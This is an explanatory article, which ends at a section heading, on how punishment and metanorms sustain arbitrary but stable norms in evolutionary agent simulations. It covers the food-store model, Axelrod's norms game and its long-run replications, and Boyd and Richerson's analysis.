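# How punishment produces arbitrary but stable norms in evolutionary agent simulations

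## What does it mean for a norm to emerge in a simulation?

In an evolutionary simulation, simple agents affect one another, and the more successful ones leave more copies of themselves. A norm emerges when the population comes to share a rule that nobody wrote into the program. In *The Effect of Noise on the Emergence of Continuous Norms*, Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2023) simulated agents that share a store of food. Each of the 100 agents starts out taking a random amount between 0 and 1 per turn, and agents can punish others for taking more than the punisher tolerates. After about 200 rounds, the average amount stops changing much, and most agents take close to it. When the researchers rerun the simulation with new random numbers, the agents settle around a different amount.

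Researchers need to explain why the agents in one population come to resemble each other, and why the behavior they settle on differs between runs, where a run is one complete execution from a fresh random start. A single run can only provide evidence about the first question, so researchers do dozens or hundreds of them. This way of studying norms goes back to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who in 1986 published a game in which agents evolve both a readiness to break a rule and a readiness to punish.

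### Agents, traits and selection

*An Early Stage Researcher's Primer on Systems Medicine Terminology* defines an agent-based model roughly as one in which the programmer gives individual entities properties and rules of behaviour, and the computer works out what happens when many of them interact. The definition covers immune cells as well as societies, and in either case the programmer writes no rule for the population as a whole.

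Each agent in the food-store model has three numerical traits: how much it takes on its turn (its bite size), how much it lets others take before it punishes them (its sanction threshold), and how hard it punishes. These traits stay the same for its whole life and pass to its offspring. The agent also has an energy total, which goes up when it eats and down a little every round.

Selection follows from rules about each agent's energy. An agent whose energy falls below 0 disappears. An agent whose energy passes 10 produces a copy of itself, and the two split the energy equally. Traits that help agents reach 10 quickly therefore become more common, without anyone scoring or selecting agents. Mutation, a small chance of error each time an agent copies itself, keeps supplying new variants.

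A standard equation describes the same process. Let p be the share of the population that follows some strategy, W the average success of those who follow it, and A the average success of everybody. Then p changes at the rate p(W − A)/A, so a strategy spreads when it does better than average and shrinks when it does worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) calls this the replicator dynamics, and points out that "evolution" here can be biological or cultural. On the biological reading, successful agents have more offspring, who inherit their genes. On the cultural reading, the arithmetic is the same, but strategies spread by imitation. Each individual compares itself with somebody picked at random and, if the other is doing better, switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the gap.

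*Normative Feeling* (Anagnou, Polani and Salge, 2024) adopts both readings for a later version of the food-store model. There is reason to keep the genetic reading, because something like punishment exists in organisms without culture. In the bacterium *Bacillus velezensis*, cells that build the colony's protective film release toxins that harm cells living in the film without helping to build it.

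The cultural reading fits the simulation less well. In the 2023 program a trait passes only from a parent to its copy, and Anagnou and colleagues list copying between members of the same generation as a future addition. Imitators can also make errors that have no genetic counterpart, since they may copy a strategy that looks successful only because of who else is around at the time. Imitation alone never introduces a behaviour that nobody currently shows, so a cultural account still needs an equivalent of mutation, such as mistakes in copying.

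### Equilibrium, and why there can be more than one

The side of the road people drive on is the usual example of a rule that could have been different. Suppose two drivers meet. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, and 0 otherwise. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) uses this game to present the theory of convention that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1969. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing their own behaviour while everybody else's stays the same. The driving game has two obvious equilibria, everybody on the right and everybody on the left.

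In a large population where a share p drives on the right, a right-driver who meets someone at random gets p on average, and a left-driver gets 1 − p. If 60% drive on the right, right-drivers average 0.6 and left-drivers 0.4, so the share of right-drivers grows. This widens the gap, and eventually everyone drives on the right. If 40% start on the right, the same process ends with everyone on the left. With these payoffs, and without the division by A, which affects only the speed, the equation gives p(1 − p)(2p − 1) as the rate of change of p. This is zero at p = 0, p = 0.5 and p = 1, so all three are equilibria, but p = 0.5 is unstable because any nudge sends the population to one end.

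If the program draws the starting mix at random, about half the runs will end with cars driving on the left and half with cars driving on the right, although the roads, the cars and the payoffs are the same in every run. A norm is arbitrary here if the population could have settled on a different behaviour under the same conditions.

A population in equilibrium does not always stay there. A stricter concept is the evolutionarily stable state, which a single mutant cannot invade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the difference with a game in which two players earn 2 each if both choose the first option and 1 each otherwise. A population that always chooses the second option is in equilibrium, since a lone mutant who tries the first still earns 1 like everybody else. But because the mutant earns no less than the others, selection does not remove it. If a second mutant appears and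 the two meet, each earns 2, and their strategy spreads.

While the first mutant is alone, its type can spread or die out only by chance. This is neutral drift, random change in a trait that selection neither favours nor opposes. Imagine that each agent in a population of fixed size carries a number that has no effect on anything. Agents die and copies of other agents replace them. After enough time, every living agent descends from a single ancestor and, recent mutations aside, carries that ancestor's number. In another run, the agents descend from a different ancestor and carry a different number. Agents in the same population therefore share a number, even though nothing holds it in place.

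Whether a norm counts as stable also depends on how long the simulation runs. The mutation step in the original 2023 program contained a bug, and Anagnou and colleagues later fixed it and reran everything for many more rounds. Populations still converged on bite sizes that differed from one population to another, but those sizes then slowly increased. They argue that each increase was smaller than the ordinary differences between agents, so it triggered little extra punishment. The shared amounts in the opening case are probably stable over hundreds of rounds, but less so over thousands.

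### Overuse and the cost of enforcing restraint

Drivers gain by matching one another, but an agent eating from a common store gains by taking more, whatever the others do. Say the store regrows by 100 units a round and 200 agents take 0.5 each, so that intake and regrowth balance. If one agent doubles its intake to 1.0, it gains half a unit, and the resulting shortage, spread over 200 agents, leaves each of them 0.0025 short. Every other agent has the same incentive, and once they have all doubled their intake, the store can feed only 100 of them. This is called the tragedy of the commons, after a 1968 essay by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. Left unchecked, selection favours the larger intake even as it shrinks the population.

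Punishment changes the sum. In the *Normative Feeling* version of the model, one act of punishment takes 0.6 units of energy from the offender and costs the punisher 0.06. An agent that grabs an extra 0.5 and runs into a single punisher is worse off than if it had held back. Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, describe the general form of this, costly punishment, as a penalty that a punisher imposes on free-riders at a cost to itself. (A free-rider takes the benefit of other people's restraint or effort and contributes none.)

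Some agents, though, will respect the limit and never punish anybody. They benefit from the protected store and keep the 0.06 that a punisher gives up. This is second-order free-riding, obeying a rule while leaving others to enforce it. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes how the obedient non-punishers displace the punishers over time, and with few punishers left, ordinary free-riders can invade again. In *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, the cooperators then die out too. Punishment is also hard to establish in the first place because, as Sasaki and Uchida note, a rare punisher among many free-riders has almost no effect.

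By this reasoning, punishment should be hard to establish and hard to maintain. The food-store result is therefore more surprising than it first appears, because agents there also use energy to punish, yet the populations still settle on shared amounts.

### What to call a norm

Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024), in *Human and nonhuman norms*, define normative regularities as "socially maintained patterns of behavioural conformity within a community", which serves here as a working definition of a norm. "Conformity" means only that the behaviour is common, and implies nothing about motives. "Socially maintained" means that other members' responses to conformity or deviation keep the pattern going, through rewards such as status and inclusion as well as through punishment. Andrews and colleagues give an example of a common behaviour that isn't a norm: people drink a lot of water on a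 hot day, which heat and biology explain. Environmental scaffolding is the opposite of social maintenance, because the surroundings leave one sensible option. Anagnou and colleagues illustrate it with a population that prefers crossing a bridge to walking over lava.

The definition suits simulations because it doesn't require agents to have any psychology. An agent made of three numbers and an energy total can't believe that anything is right or wrong. Many researchers object to the definition for the same reason. According to *Modelling social norms*, most definitions in the social sciences refer to beliefs about what others do and what they should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) treats norms as rules, which typically show up in regularities maintained by sanctions and social pressure. Axelrod stayed closer to behaviour, defining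 a norm by how regularly people act in a certain way and how often others punish them when they don't.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) contains two objections to defining norms by common behaviour, and the working definition answers only the first. If a norm were just a recurrent pattern of behaviour, brushing one's teeth every morning would be as much a norm as a shared rule of fairness. The working definition avoids this by requiring that norms be socially maintained, since people brush their teeth whether or not others do. The second objection concerns the Ik, a people whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied during a famine. Hungry hunters went out alone so that nobody could expect them to share the catch. The norm of sharing still had force, because the hunters were trying to avoid it, but sharing itself was hard to observe. A definition that starts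 from common behaviour has difficulty with such a norm, and so does any simulation that detects norms by measuring what agents do.

Things other than punishment can also maintain a norm. *A norm about harvest division* found that Derung farmers divide a joint harvest by household, although most of them would rather divide it by labour and those who depart from the custom face no social penalty. Anagnou and colleagues use a stricter definition. Besides regularity and social maintenance, they require that the population could have settled on a different behaviour under the same conditions. Whether a norm has to be arbitrary in this way is open to dispute, but the requirement has the advantage of being measurable.

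### Reading the two kinds of spread

Older models with a yes-or-no choice often used a cut-off, such as counting a norm as present once 80% of agents behave alike. This doesn't work when the behaviour is an amount, since hardly any two agents will take exactly the same amount. Anagnou and colleagues instead measure the spread of the amounts twice.

Within-run spread measures how much the agents in one population differ. It is the variance of their bite sizes (the average squared distance from the population's mean), averaged over all runs. A low value means that agents within populations have converged on similar bite sizes. Between-run spread measures how much the populations differ from each other, and is the variance of the runs' mean bite sizes. A high value is a sign that the norms are arbitrary.

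The invented figures in the table show how the two combine. Each row gives the final average bite size for each of three runs.

| What happened | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Within-run spread | Between-run spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents agree, runs differ | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.0002 | 0.06 |
| Agents agree, runs agree | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.0002 | 0.00007 |
| Agents never agree | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 |

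In the top two rows, the agents in each run are within 0.02 of that run's average, so both rows show convergence. Only the top row suggests that several outcomes were possible. In the middle row, every population reached nearly the same high value, as one would expect if the situation allowed a single outcome. In the bottom row, half of each population takes 0.2 and half takes 0.8, so the averages match perfectly even though no behaviour is common to the whole population. The between-run figure therefore means little unless the within-run figure is low.

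The initial spread of bite sizes is a useful baseline. If bite sizes begin as uniform random draws between 0 and 1, their variance is 1/12, or about 0.083, and their standard deviation is about 0.29. *Normative Feeling* lists the starting variance as 0.29 in its results table, so some of the table's entries may be standard deviations, which would change how large the differences between runs are.

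Outcomes can vary more or less between runs, and arbitrariness may also be a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reports Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman's view that a solution is more or less arbitrary depending on factors such as how likely it was to emerge and how likely it is to last. On this view, a model's outcome is more arbitrary if 50 runs out of 100 end on the left than if only two do.

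These measures can't distinguish social maintenance from drift, however. The useless lucky number from earlier would have low within-run spread and high between-run spread, like the top row of the table. Drift is plausible in these models. In the 2023 program, the traits that control how erratically agents behave wandered like random walks, and Anagnou and colleagues suggest that some of the convergence in small populations may have come from drift. For the later model, they added a dummy stimulus, a signal unconnected to anything in the simulated world, and let the agents' sensitivity to it evolve along with everything else. Selection doesn't act on that sensitivity, so it provides a baseline for what chance alone produces.

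## What did Axelrod's norms game find, and did the finding hold?

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, Axelrod looked for the conditions under which people come to cooperate without a central authority to make them. He built a game with one forbidden act, which he called defecting, and gave cheating on an exam as an example. The forbidden act is the same in every run, so only the strength of the norm against it can vary, whereas the food-store model can produce different rules in different runs. Several teams have since rebuilt the game from scratch, and their results differ from Axelrod's and from one another's, which makes it a useful test of how much a few runs of a simulation can establish.

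### The rules

The game has 20 players, each with two traits. Boldness sets how readily a player defects, and vengefulness is the probability that a player punishes a defector it has seen. Each trait takes one of eight values, from 0/7 to 7/7, which the program stores as three binary digits. A strategy is six binary digits, so there are 64 possible strategies. The program draws the 20 starting strategies at random.

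In each generation every player gets four chances to defect. For each chance the program draws a number S between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. S is the probability that any given other player will see the act. The player knows S and defects if S is lower than its boldness. A player with boldness 2/7 defects when S is under about 0.29, one at 7/7 defects every time, and one at 0 never does.

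A player who defects gains 3 points (T, for temptation) and takes 1 point from each of the 19 others (H, for hurt). Each of the others sees the defection with probability S, and anyone who sees it may punish the defector. Each punishment takes 9 points from the defector (P) and 2 from the punisher (E, the enforcement cost). If a player doesn't defect, nobody's score changes.

Axelrod follows one player from a starting population, whom he calls Lee. Lee has boldness 2/7 and vengefulness 4/7, and this is how one generation went:

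| Event | Points each time | Times | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee defects | +3 | 1 | +3 |
| Another player punishes Lee | −9 | 1 | −9 |
| Other players defect | −1 | 36 | −36 |
| Lee punishes a defector | −2 | 9 | −18 |
| Lee's score | | | −60 |

Most of Lee's loss comes from other players' defections, which Lee can't control and which hurt everybody to a similar degree. The 18 points lost by punishing come from Lee's own vengefulness, and a player with the same boldness and luck but no vengefulness would have finished on −42.

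Players then leave copies according to their scores. A player with an average score leaves one, a player one standard deviation above the average leaves two, and a player one standard deviation below leaves none. The program keeps the population at 20. During copying, it flips each binary digit with a probability of 1%, or a little over one mutation per generation across the population. Axelrod thought that, for norms, the most natural way to interpret this copying was as imitation.

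### Five runs and three outcomes

Axelrod ran the game five times, for 100 generations each. One run ended with moderate vengefulness and almost no boldness, which he counted as a partly established norm. Two ended with little of either trait. The other two ended with high boldness and almost no vengefulness, so players defected freely and nobody punished them.

Axelrod's five runs produced three kinds of outcome, but the populations in them followed a single path. To check whether the game had several equilibria, like the game of choosing which side of the road to drive on, he pooled all 500 populations, grouped those with similar averages, and worked out where each group was one generation later.

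Boldness falls first because bold players are punished so heavily that they leave few copies. Populations start with both traits averaging about one half. If a player defects when each of the 19 others has an even chance of seeing it, about half see it and about half of those punish. The defector gains 3 points but takes 4.75 punishments on average and loses about 43 points.

Vengefulness falls next, because a punisher loses 2 points and gains nothing directly. Punishing does hurt a competitor, which helps somewhat because selection works on relative scores, but taking 9 points from one player lowers the average of the other 19 by less than half a point. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the game and reported in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* that being vengeful is a disadvantage in the vast majority of possible populations. They give an exception in which two players always defect and the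 other 18 never defect or punish. Either defector would then get the highest score by turning vengeful, since it would be punishing its only rival.

Then boldness comes back. With these payoffs, a mutant with boldness 1/7 in a population of non-defectors outscores the others once average vengefulness drops below about a third. Below about one twentieth, even a mutant that defects every time does too. Its descendants take over, and Axelrod calls the result "a sad but stable state".

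The five runs had therefore ended at different points on the way to the same outcome. Boldness varied widely between runs at generation 100, which is supposed to be a sign of arbitrariness, even though the game has only one final outcome. The spread between runs is informative only once the runs have stopped changing.

Longer runs support Axelrod's reading. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems*, repeated the game ten times for 100 generations and got the same three outcomes, with seven of the ten populations low in both boldness and vengefulness. In one run, boldness stayed low until about generation 60, when a single bold mutant appeared among players who had almost stopped punishing, and average boldness rose rapidly to 1. When they extended the game to a million generations, the norm collapsed in all ten runs.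 Galan and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations, and the norm collapsed almost every time. When Mahmoud and colleagues switched mutation off, none of their 1,000 runs collapsed, because no bold mutant could appear.

### Punishing those who do not punish

Axelrod's remedy was the metanorm, a rule that players must punish anyone who fails to punish a defection. His example comes from Texas in 1930, where a white mob burned down a courthouse to kill a black prisoner inside. When one man in the crowd called it a shame, somebody hit him in the mouth with a bottle and broke several of his teeth. So a metanorm can sustain a vicious norm as well as a good one.

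In the metanorms game, a player who sees a defection and does not punish it can be punished too. Each of the 18 remaining players sees this failure with the same probability S and, if it does, punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. The punished player loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2, as before. Nobody punishes a failure to metapunish.

A single number, vengefulness, governs both punishing defectors and metapunishing. Axelrod called this a critical assumption because he worried that the norm would unravel if the two were separate traits. Players could first avoid the loss from metapunishing while still punishing defectors, and once few players metapunished, there would be no reason to punish defectors either. He guessed that the two kinds of anger go together in real people, but left the question to empirical research.

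The norm became established in all five runs of the metanorms game. Vengefulness rose to very high levels and boldness fell close to zero. Players punished to protect themselves, and because nearly everyone punished, defecting brought no net benefit. Axelrod noted that the population must start with enough vengefulness for this to happen.

### A thousand runs of a million generations

Galan and Izquierdo ran the metanorms game 1,000 times. After 100 generations, where Axelrod's five runs ended, the norm was almost always in place, as he had found. Over a million generations, however, it collapsed in nearly 70% of the runs, according to Mahmoud and colleagues.

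To understand the collapse, Galan and Izquierdo worked out which populations are evolutionarily stable in a simplified mathematical version of the game, where boldness and vengefulness can take any value between 0 and 1. They counted a population as stable if all players have the same expected score and any single mutant would do strictly worse than the others, while leaving the others' scores equal to one another. The plain norms game has one stable state, total collapse, in which everyone has boldness 1 and vengefulness 0. The metanorms game has that state and a second one, in which everyone has vengefulness 1 and boldness 4/169.

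In a fully vengeful population, everyone punishes every defection they see. If each player has probability S of seeing a given defection, the defector gains 3 points and expects to lose 171 × S, because each of the 19 others who sees it takes away 9 points. Every other player loses 1 point from the defection and, on average, 2 × S from punishing it. The defector's advantage over the rest is therefore 4 − 169 × S, which is positive only if S is below 4/169, or about 0.024. The best policy in such a population is to defect only when any given player has less than about a 1 in 42 chance of noticing.

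Collapse is stable because a lone enforcer loses too many points to reverse it. Suppose everybody always defects and nobody punishes, and one mutant with full vengefulness appears. In a single generation, the mutant would punish defectors about 38 times and players who hadn't punished defectors about 456 times, losing 2 points each time. It would lose about 990 points from punishing, while each of the others would lose about 230 from being punished.

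The orderly state is less secure. A witness who punishes a defector loses 2 points. A witness who doesn't faces 18 others who may notice, and if all of them are fully vengeful, the expected loss is 162 × S. When S is below about 1/81, a witness loses fewer points by letting the defector off. Very timid players defect only when S is about this low, so if boldness drifts a little below 4/169, punishing becomes the worse strategy. Vengefulness then falls, which makes it even safer to let defectors off, and boldness rises.

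### Drift in a well-behaved population

In the program, boldness moves in steps of 1/7. The lowest value above zero is about six times 4/169, so under a strong norm the population tends to settle at a boldness of exactly zero, and nobody defects. Everyone then scores zero whatever their vengefulness, so vengefulness drifts, like the lucky number from the previous section.

While players obey the norm, there is no selection pressure to keep them vengeful, so vengefulness drifts until a mutation makes a player bold. If vengefulness is still high, the bold mutant does badly, and so do players who don't punish it, so selection pushes vengefulness back up. If vengefulness has drifted low enough, the mutant prospers and the population heads for collapse.

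How fast vengefulness drifts depends on what happens when all 20 players have equal scores, which Axelrod's description leaves unclear. In that case the standard deviation is zero, so every player is technically one standard deviation above the average and should leave two copies. Galan and Izquierdo followed this rule, which produced 40 players, and then removed 20 at random. They noted that handling ties differently could change the long-run results.

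Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having each player leave a single copy when all had done equally well, arguing that doubling everyone makes no sense in that case. With everything else the same, 128 of 1,000 runs (13%) ended in collapse after a million generations, compared with nearly 70% under the doubling rule. They also recorded one generation under the doubling rule in a population with no boldness. The number of players with vengefulness 0 rose from 5 to 8, the number with 0.8 rose from 4 to 5, and the number with 1 fell from 11 to 7. Average vengefulness fell from 0.71 to 0.55 without any selection.

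Both teams found that the metanorm can fail in the long run, but the share of runs in which it fails depends heavily on a tie-breaking rule that has no obvious counterpart in human societies. The 70% figure therefore applies only to one version of the program and is not a general estimate of how often metanorms fail.

### Changing the settings

Galan and Izquierdo expected the norm to collapse sooner if mutations were rarer, because each bold mutant gives selection a chance to restore vengefulness. At a mutation rate of 0.001 instead of 0.01, a mutation occurs only about once every eight generations, so vengefulness has more time to drift in between. The norm did collapse much sooner, after about 25,000 generations instead of 300,000 by Mahmoud and colleagues' reading, and collapsed populations were less likely to recover.

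Mahmoud and colleagues found a more complicated pattern with their own tie rule:

| Version of the metanorms game | Mutation rate | Runs | Generations | Runs ending in collapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Axelrod | 0.01 | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| Galan and Izquierdo | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | nearly 70% |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 13% |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 40% |
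| Mahmoud and colleagues | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

In a further series with only ten runs per setting, collapse was most common at a mutation rate of about 0.005, where it happened in eight of the ten runs. Mahmoud and colleagues don't explain the relation between mutation rate and collapse, but the tie rule probably accounts for part of it. Under their rule, a generation without defections copies the population exactly, so vengefulness can then change only through mutation, and it barely changes if mutation is very rare. Under Galan and Izquierdo's rule, random removal keeps changing vengefulness in every generation without defections, and rare mutation does not counter this drift.

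The size of the metapunishment matters too. Galan and Izquierdo thought Axelrod's payoffs were extreme. In one round a player can gain 3 points from defecting, but can lose up to 171 for it and up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. They cite the sociologists Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuyuki Takahashi, who observed that people may grumble at a colleague who comes late to a meeting but seldom at those who didn't complain about it. So Galan and Izquierdo divided both metanorm payoffs by ten, to a loss of 0.9 points for a player who fails to punish and 0.2 for whoever punishes that player. The orderly stable state disappeared and the norm collapsed quickly.

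The earlier arithmetic explains this result. The expected loss from letting a defector off is now 16.2 × S, which exceeds the 2 points saved only when S is above about 0.12, and players in a vengeful population defect only at much lower values of S. An earlier paper by Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, objects that this result was a foregone conclusion, because a witness can now lose more points by punishing than by looking away. It calls the test of sanction sizes "not extensive", which is fair, since Galan and Izquierdo tried only one reduced pair of values. Still, Axelrod set metapunishment equal to punishment without evidence, and his result depends on metapunishment being large.

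Surprisingly, the norm held in almost every case when Galan and Izquierdo raised the temptation to defect from 3 to 10, in runs of up to 200,000 generations. The best boldness in a fully vengeful population rises from 4/169 to 11/169, so defections are easier to see, and so are players who let them pass. With the eight-step traits, a mutant with boldness 1/7 starts to prosper once average vengefulness drops to about 0.9, whereas with a temptation of 3 it has to drift down to roughly a third. Defections therefore return while most players are still vengeful, and metapunishment brings vengefulness back up. According to Galan and Izquierdo, lowering the punishment for defecting has a very similar effect. With a metanorm in place, it may be easier to enforce a rule that people are often tempted to break.

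They also replaced the rule for choosing who leaves copies. In a random tournament, the program picks two players at random, copies the one with the higher score, and repeats this 20 times. In a roulette wheel, a player's chance of leaving a copy is proportional to how far its score exceeds the lowest score. In average selection, everyone at or above the average leaves two copies and everyone below leaves none. All three fit Axelrod's idea that successful strategies spread, but they are noisier than his rule, so vengefulness can drift further in a single generation. Results varied a lot between the three rules. With the random tournament, populations collapsed quickly, and the long-run probability of finding a population in collapse was close to 1.

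### Why the starting point stops mattering

Axelrod said that metanorms can prevent defections if the initial conditions are favourable enough. Galan and Izquierdo show mathematically that, in the long run, initial conditions make no difference, whatever the payoffs.

A list of all 20 players' strategies describes a population. There are 64 to the power of 20 possible lists, a number with 37 digits. The next generation's list depends only on the current list and chance, so the process is a Markov chain. Because mutation can flip any binary digit, every list has some chance, however small, of turning into any other list in a single generation.

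Let X be any one list, and let ε be the smallest probability, over all possible current lists, of reaching X in the next generation. Since mutation can reach X from any list and the number of lists is finite, ε is greater than zero. Suppose one population starts out orderly and another starts out lawless. Whatever state each is in, it has at least a probability of ε of landing on X next. We can therefore model the two populations with a shared coin that comes up heads with probability ε in every generation and, when it does, sends both to X. The coin eventually comes up heads, and from then on both populations have the same probabilities of every future outcome, so their starting points no longer matter.

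After enough time, the chance that the population is in a given state is therefore the same whatever state it started in. This chance is also the fraction of time that one very long run spends in that state. If about 70% of Galan and Izquierdo's runs are in collapse at a late date, a single endless run would be in collapse about 70% of the time and would occasionally return to the norm.

The argument depends on mutation. *Axelrod's metanorms models*, a short mathematical note on the game, points out that without mutation, any population in which all players share one strategy would stay that way forever, so the outcome would depend on the start. Mahmoud and colleagues saw something close to this when they ran the metanorms game without mutation. Almost all runs kept high vengefulness, but some also kept high boldness, with players defecting and punishing one another indefinitely. The mix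 of strategies in the first generation determined the outcome, and running the game longer did not change it. In *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies*, Sobkowicz (2003) studied a modified game with much larger populations and found that mutation led to very similar final states whatever the start. Without it, some populations stopped changing at states far from those that even a little mutation would have produced.

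The theorem doesn't give the time that forgetting takes. The coin could be extremely biased, since the chance of flipping all 120 binary digits at once is 1 in 10^240. Only simulation shows that forgetting takes some hundreds of thousands of generations with Axelrod's settings. Mahmoud and colleagues saw no collapses at their lowest mutation rate, so collapse there must be rare or take longer than a million generations, but it can still happen.

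The same reasoning applies to arbitrary norms. In a finite population of drivers who occasionally switch sides by mistake, enough mistakes will eventually coincide to move everyone from the right to the left. Given unlimited time, every run would spend the same share of it on each side. In a simulation with this kind of mutation, an arbitrary norm can be stable only in the sense that the time between population-wide switches is long compared with the run.

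Nothing in the model fixes how much real time a generation represents, so Galan and Izquierdo reject the objection that the limit is irrelevant because real societies change their institutions long before a million generations have passed. A million generations last about 2,700 years if each is one day on which people copy their more successful neighbours, and 25 million years if each is 25 years. Galan and Izquierdo add that the short runs bear only on whether metanorms can delay a collapse, not on whether they can prevent one. This seems right, although a norm that lasts for hundreds of thousands of rounds of imitation would count as durable by most human standards.

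### Whether the two kinds of vengefulness must be one trait

Prietula and Conway (2009), in *The evolution of metanorms*, tested Axelrod's worry about unravelling. They first repeated both games with 100 runs of 1,000 generations each, and confirmed that the metanorm greatly reduces boldness and defection. Then they let the readiness to metapunish evolve as a third trait, instead of tying it to vengefulness. The norm still emerged, and boldness, vengefulness and defection did not differ significantly from the linked version. Players became about 40% less ready to punish a failure to punish than to punish a defection, so they enforced the norm with less effort. Prietula and Conway conclude that the two traits don't need to be linked.

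Sobkowicz had already separated the traits and got a different answer. In his version, only the first player to notice a defection punishes it, so penalties don't accumulate. In populations where everyone can see everyone else, the readiness to metapunish always fell to zero. This follows from Axelrod's reasoning, since metapunishing lowers a player's payoff and nobody is punished for omitting it. But the norm didn't necessarily collapse too. One metapunisher can police such a population, so occasional mutants kept players vengeful as long as being metapunished reduced a player's payoff more than punishing a defector did. Defection then depended on whether the temptation was larger than the punishment.

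Prietula and Conway's runs were also short, at a thousand generations. That is long enough for a norm to appear, but in Galan and Izquierdo's runs the metanorm usually took far longer to fail, even with the two traits linked. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without the link, because players who obey and leave enforcement to others would do better, but they didn't test this. Prietula and Conway also used a different reproduction rule, which combines the boldness of one successful player with the vengefulness of another. Their result shows that the link isn't needed to establish the norm, but not whether it is needed to keep it.

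Prietula and Conway also repeated Axelrod's variant in which a strong group of 20 plays against a weak group of 10. Members of each group defect against the other group, and a punishment from the weak group costs a strong defector only 3 points. Axelrod had reported that metanorms make it easier for the strong group to restrain the weak than the reverse. With a single vengefulness trait, they found that boldness stayed above the midpoint of its scale in both groups. Letting the two kinds of vengefulness evolve separately made a clear difference here. The weak group largely stopped defecting while the strong group continued, so the norm bound only the weak group.

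### Who sees whom, and who copies whom

In Axelrod's game, any player may see any other. Galán, Łatek and Rizi (2011), in *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks*, placed the players on networks in which each interacts with only some of the others. They found that whether metanorms sustain cooperation depends strongly on the network's structure, including the average number of connections and how often a player's contacts are connected to one another.

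Mahmoud and colleagues pointed out that in the original metanorms game, a player can punish another for ignoring a defection that the punisher never saw. When they let only players who had seen the defection metapunish, metapunishment became less frequent and norms again tended to collapse.

They also replaced reproduction with imitation, because agents in systems such as file-sharing networks can't be deleted and copied. When every badly performing agent copied the best one, the norm was in place after 100 rounds but had collapsed after a million. The top scorer in any round may just have been lucky, having defected unseen or let a defection go unpunished without being punished for it, and copying spreads its strategy to all the poor performers at once. When agents instead copied a random agent with an above-average score, the norm was still in place after a million rounds in every run.

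## Why can punishment hold almost any behaviour in place?

Axelrod's game had a single forbidden act. In 1992 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published a more general analysis, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. They found that punishers can keep a costly behaviour going whether or not it benefits their group, so the norms that punishment sustains can be arbitrary.

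### A sketch of the argument

A rough sketch, much simpler than the paper's model, shows why. In a group of n people who share a rule, somebody who breaks it gains g, which may be food, money or the effort saved by not complying. Each of the other n − 1 members then punishes the offender, doing damage p. The offender ends up with g − (n − 1)p, so conforming is better for them whenever (n − 1)p is greater than g.

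Suppose a group has 20 people, breaking the rule gains 5 points, and each punisher takes 0.5 points from the offender. If all 19 others punish, the offender loses 9.5 points and ends up 4.5 points worse off. Eleven punishers would be enough to make breaking the rule a net loss, since together they take away 5.5 points.

The inequality doesn't depend on what the rule is or whom it benefits. The rule could be to take at most 0.3 units of food, or at most 0.6, or never to eat shellfish. It could even be harmful. Suppose each person's compliance also lowers every other member's score by 0.1 points. When all 20 comply, each loses 5 points through their own compliance and 1.9 through everyone else's, so they are all 6.9 points worse off than without the rule. But anyone who stops complying alone gets 5 points back and loses 9.5 to punishment.

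The severity of the punishment limits which rules can last. A rule that required agents to give up 10 points would fail in this group, because an offender never loses more than 9.5.

Withdrawing cooperation is a much less flexible way to enforce norms than punishment. The philosopher Chandra Sripada, in *Punishment and the strategic structure of moral systems*, points out that it harms innocent people too. If ten people each cooperate only as long as everyone else does, and one defects, the other nine have to stop cooperating with one another as well. It also works only where other people's violations hurt the offender. For example, parents can't deter a neighbour from beating his child by beating their own. Punishment can take any form, so a community can enforce a food taboo with beatings or public humiliation.

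### Boyd and Richerson's model

In the 1992 model, as Sripada describes it, a large group plays the same game repeatedly with no fixed end. In each round, players first choose whether to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Each player then decides whether to punish each other player, depending on what that other player has done. Punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by k and the target's by h.

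Boyd and Richerson studied players who cooperate, punish defectors, and also punish anyone who fails to punish. This strategy applies Axelrod's metanorm to every failure to punish. If h is large enough, a population of these "moralistic" players can resist any rare mutant, however big the group is. In the sketch, for example, suppose k is 0.1, h is 0.5, and one of the 20 players defects. A player who doesn't punish the defector saves 0.1 points but loses 9 when the 18 others punish them.

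They also found a milder outcome that needs no metanorm. When one person gains more from other people's cooperation than they lose by forcing everyone else to cooperate, punishers do well while they are rare. But according to Henrich and Boyd's summary of the result in the paper discussed below, second-order free-riding keeps punishment from rising above a modest frequency.

Sripada extends the model from cooperation to "anything else" by replacing the first phase with a choice between following a rule and violating it, with any payoffs. The second phase stays the same. Sripada concludes that there is probably an equilibrium in which everyone follows the rule and punishes violators, as long as the punishment is severe enough and something keeps the punishers punishing. Game theorists had known a related result, the folk theorem, for decades. If players interact often enough and care enough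 about the future, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, provided each player gets at least what they could secure alone.

### Who pays for punishing

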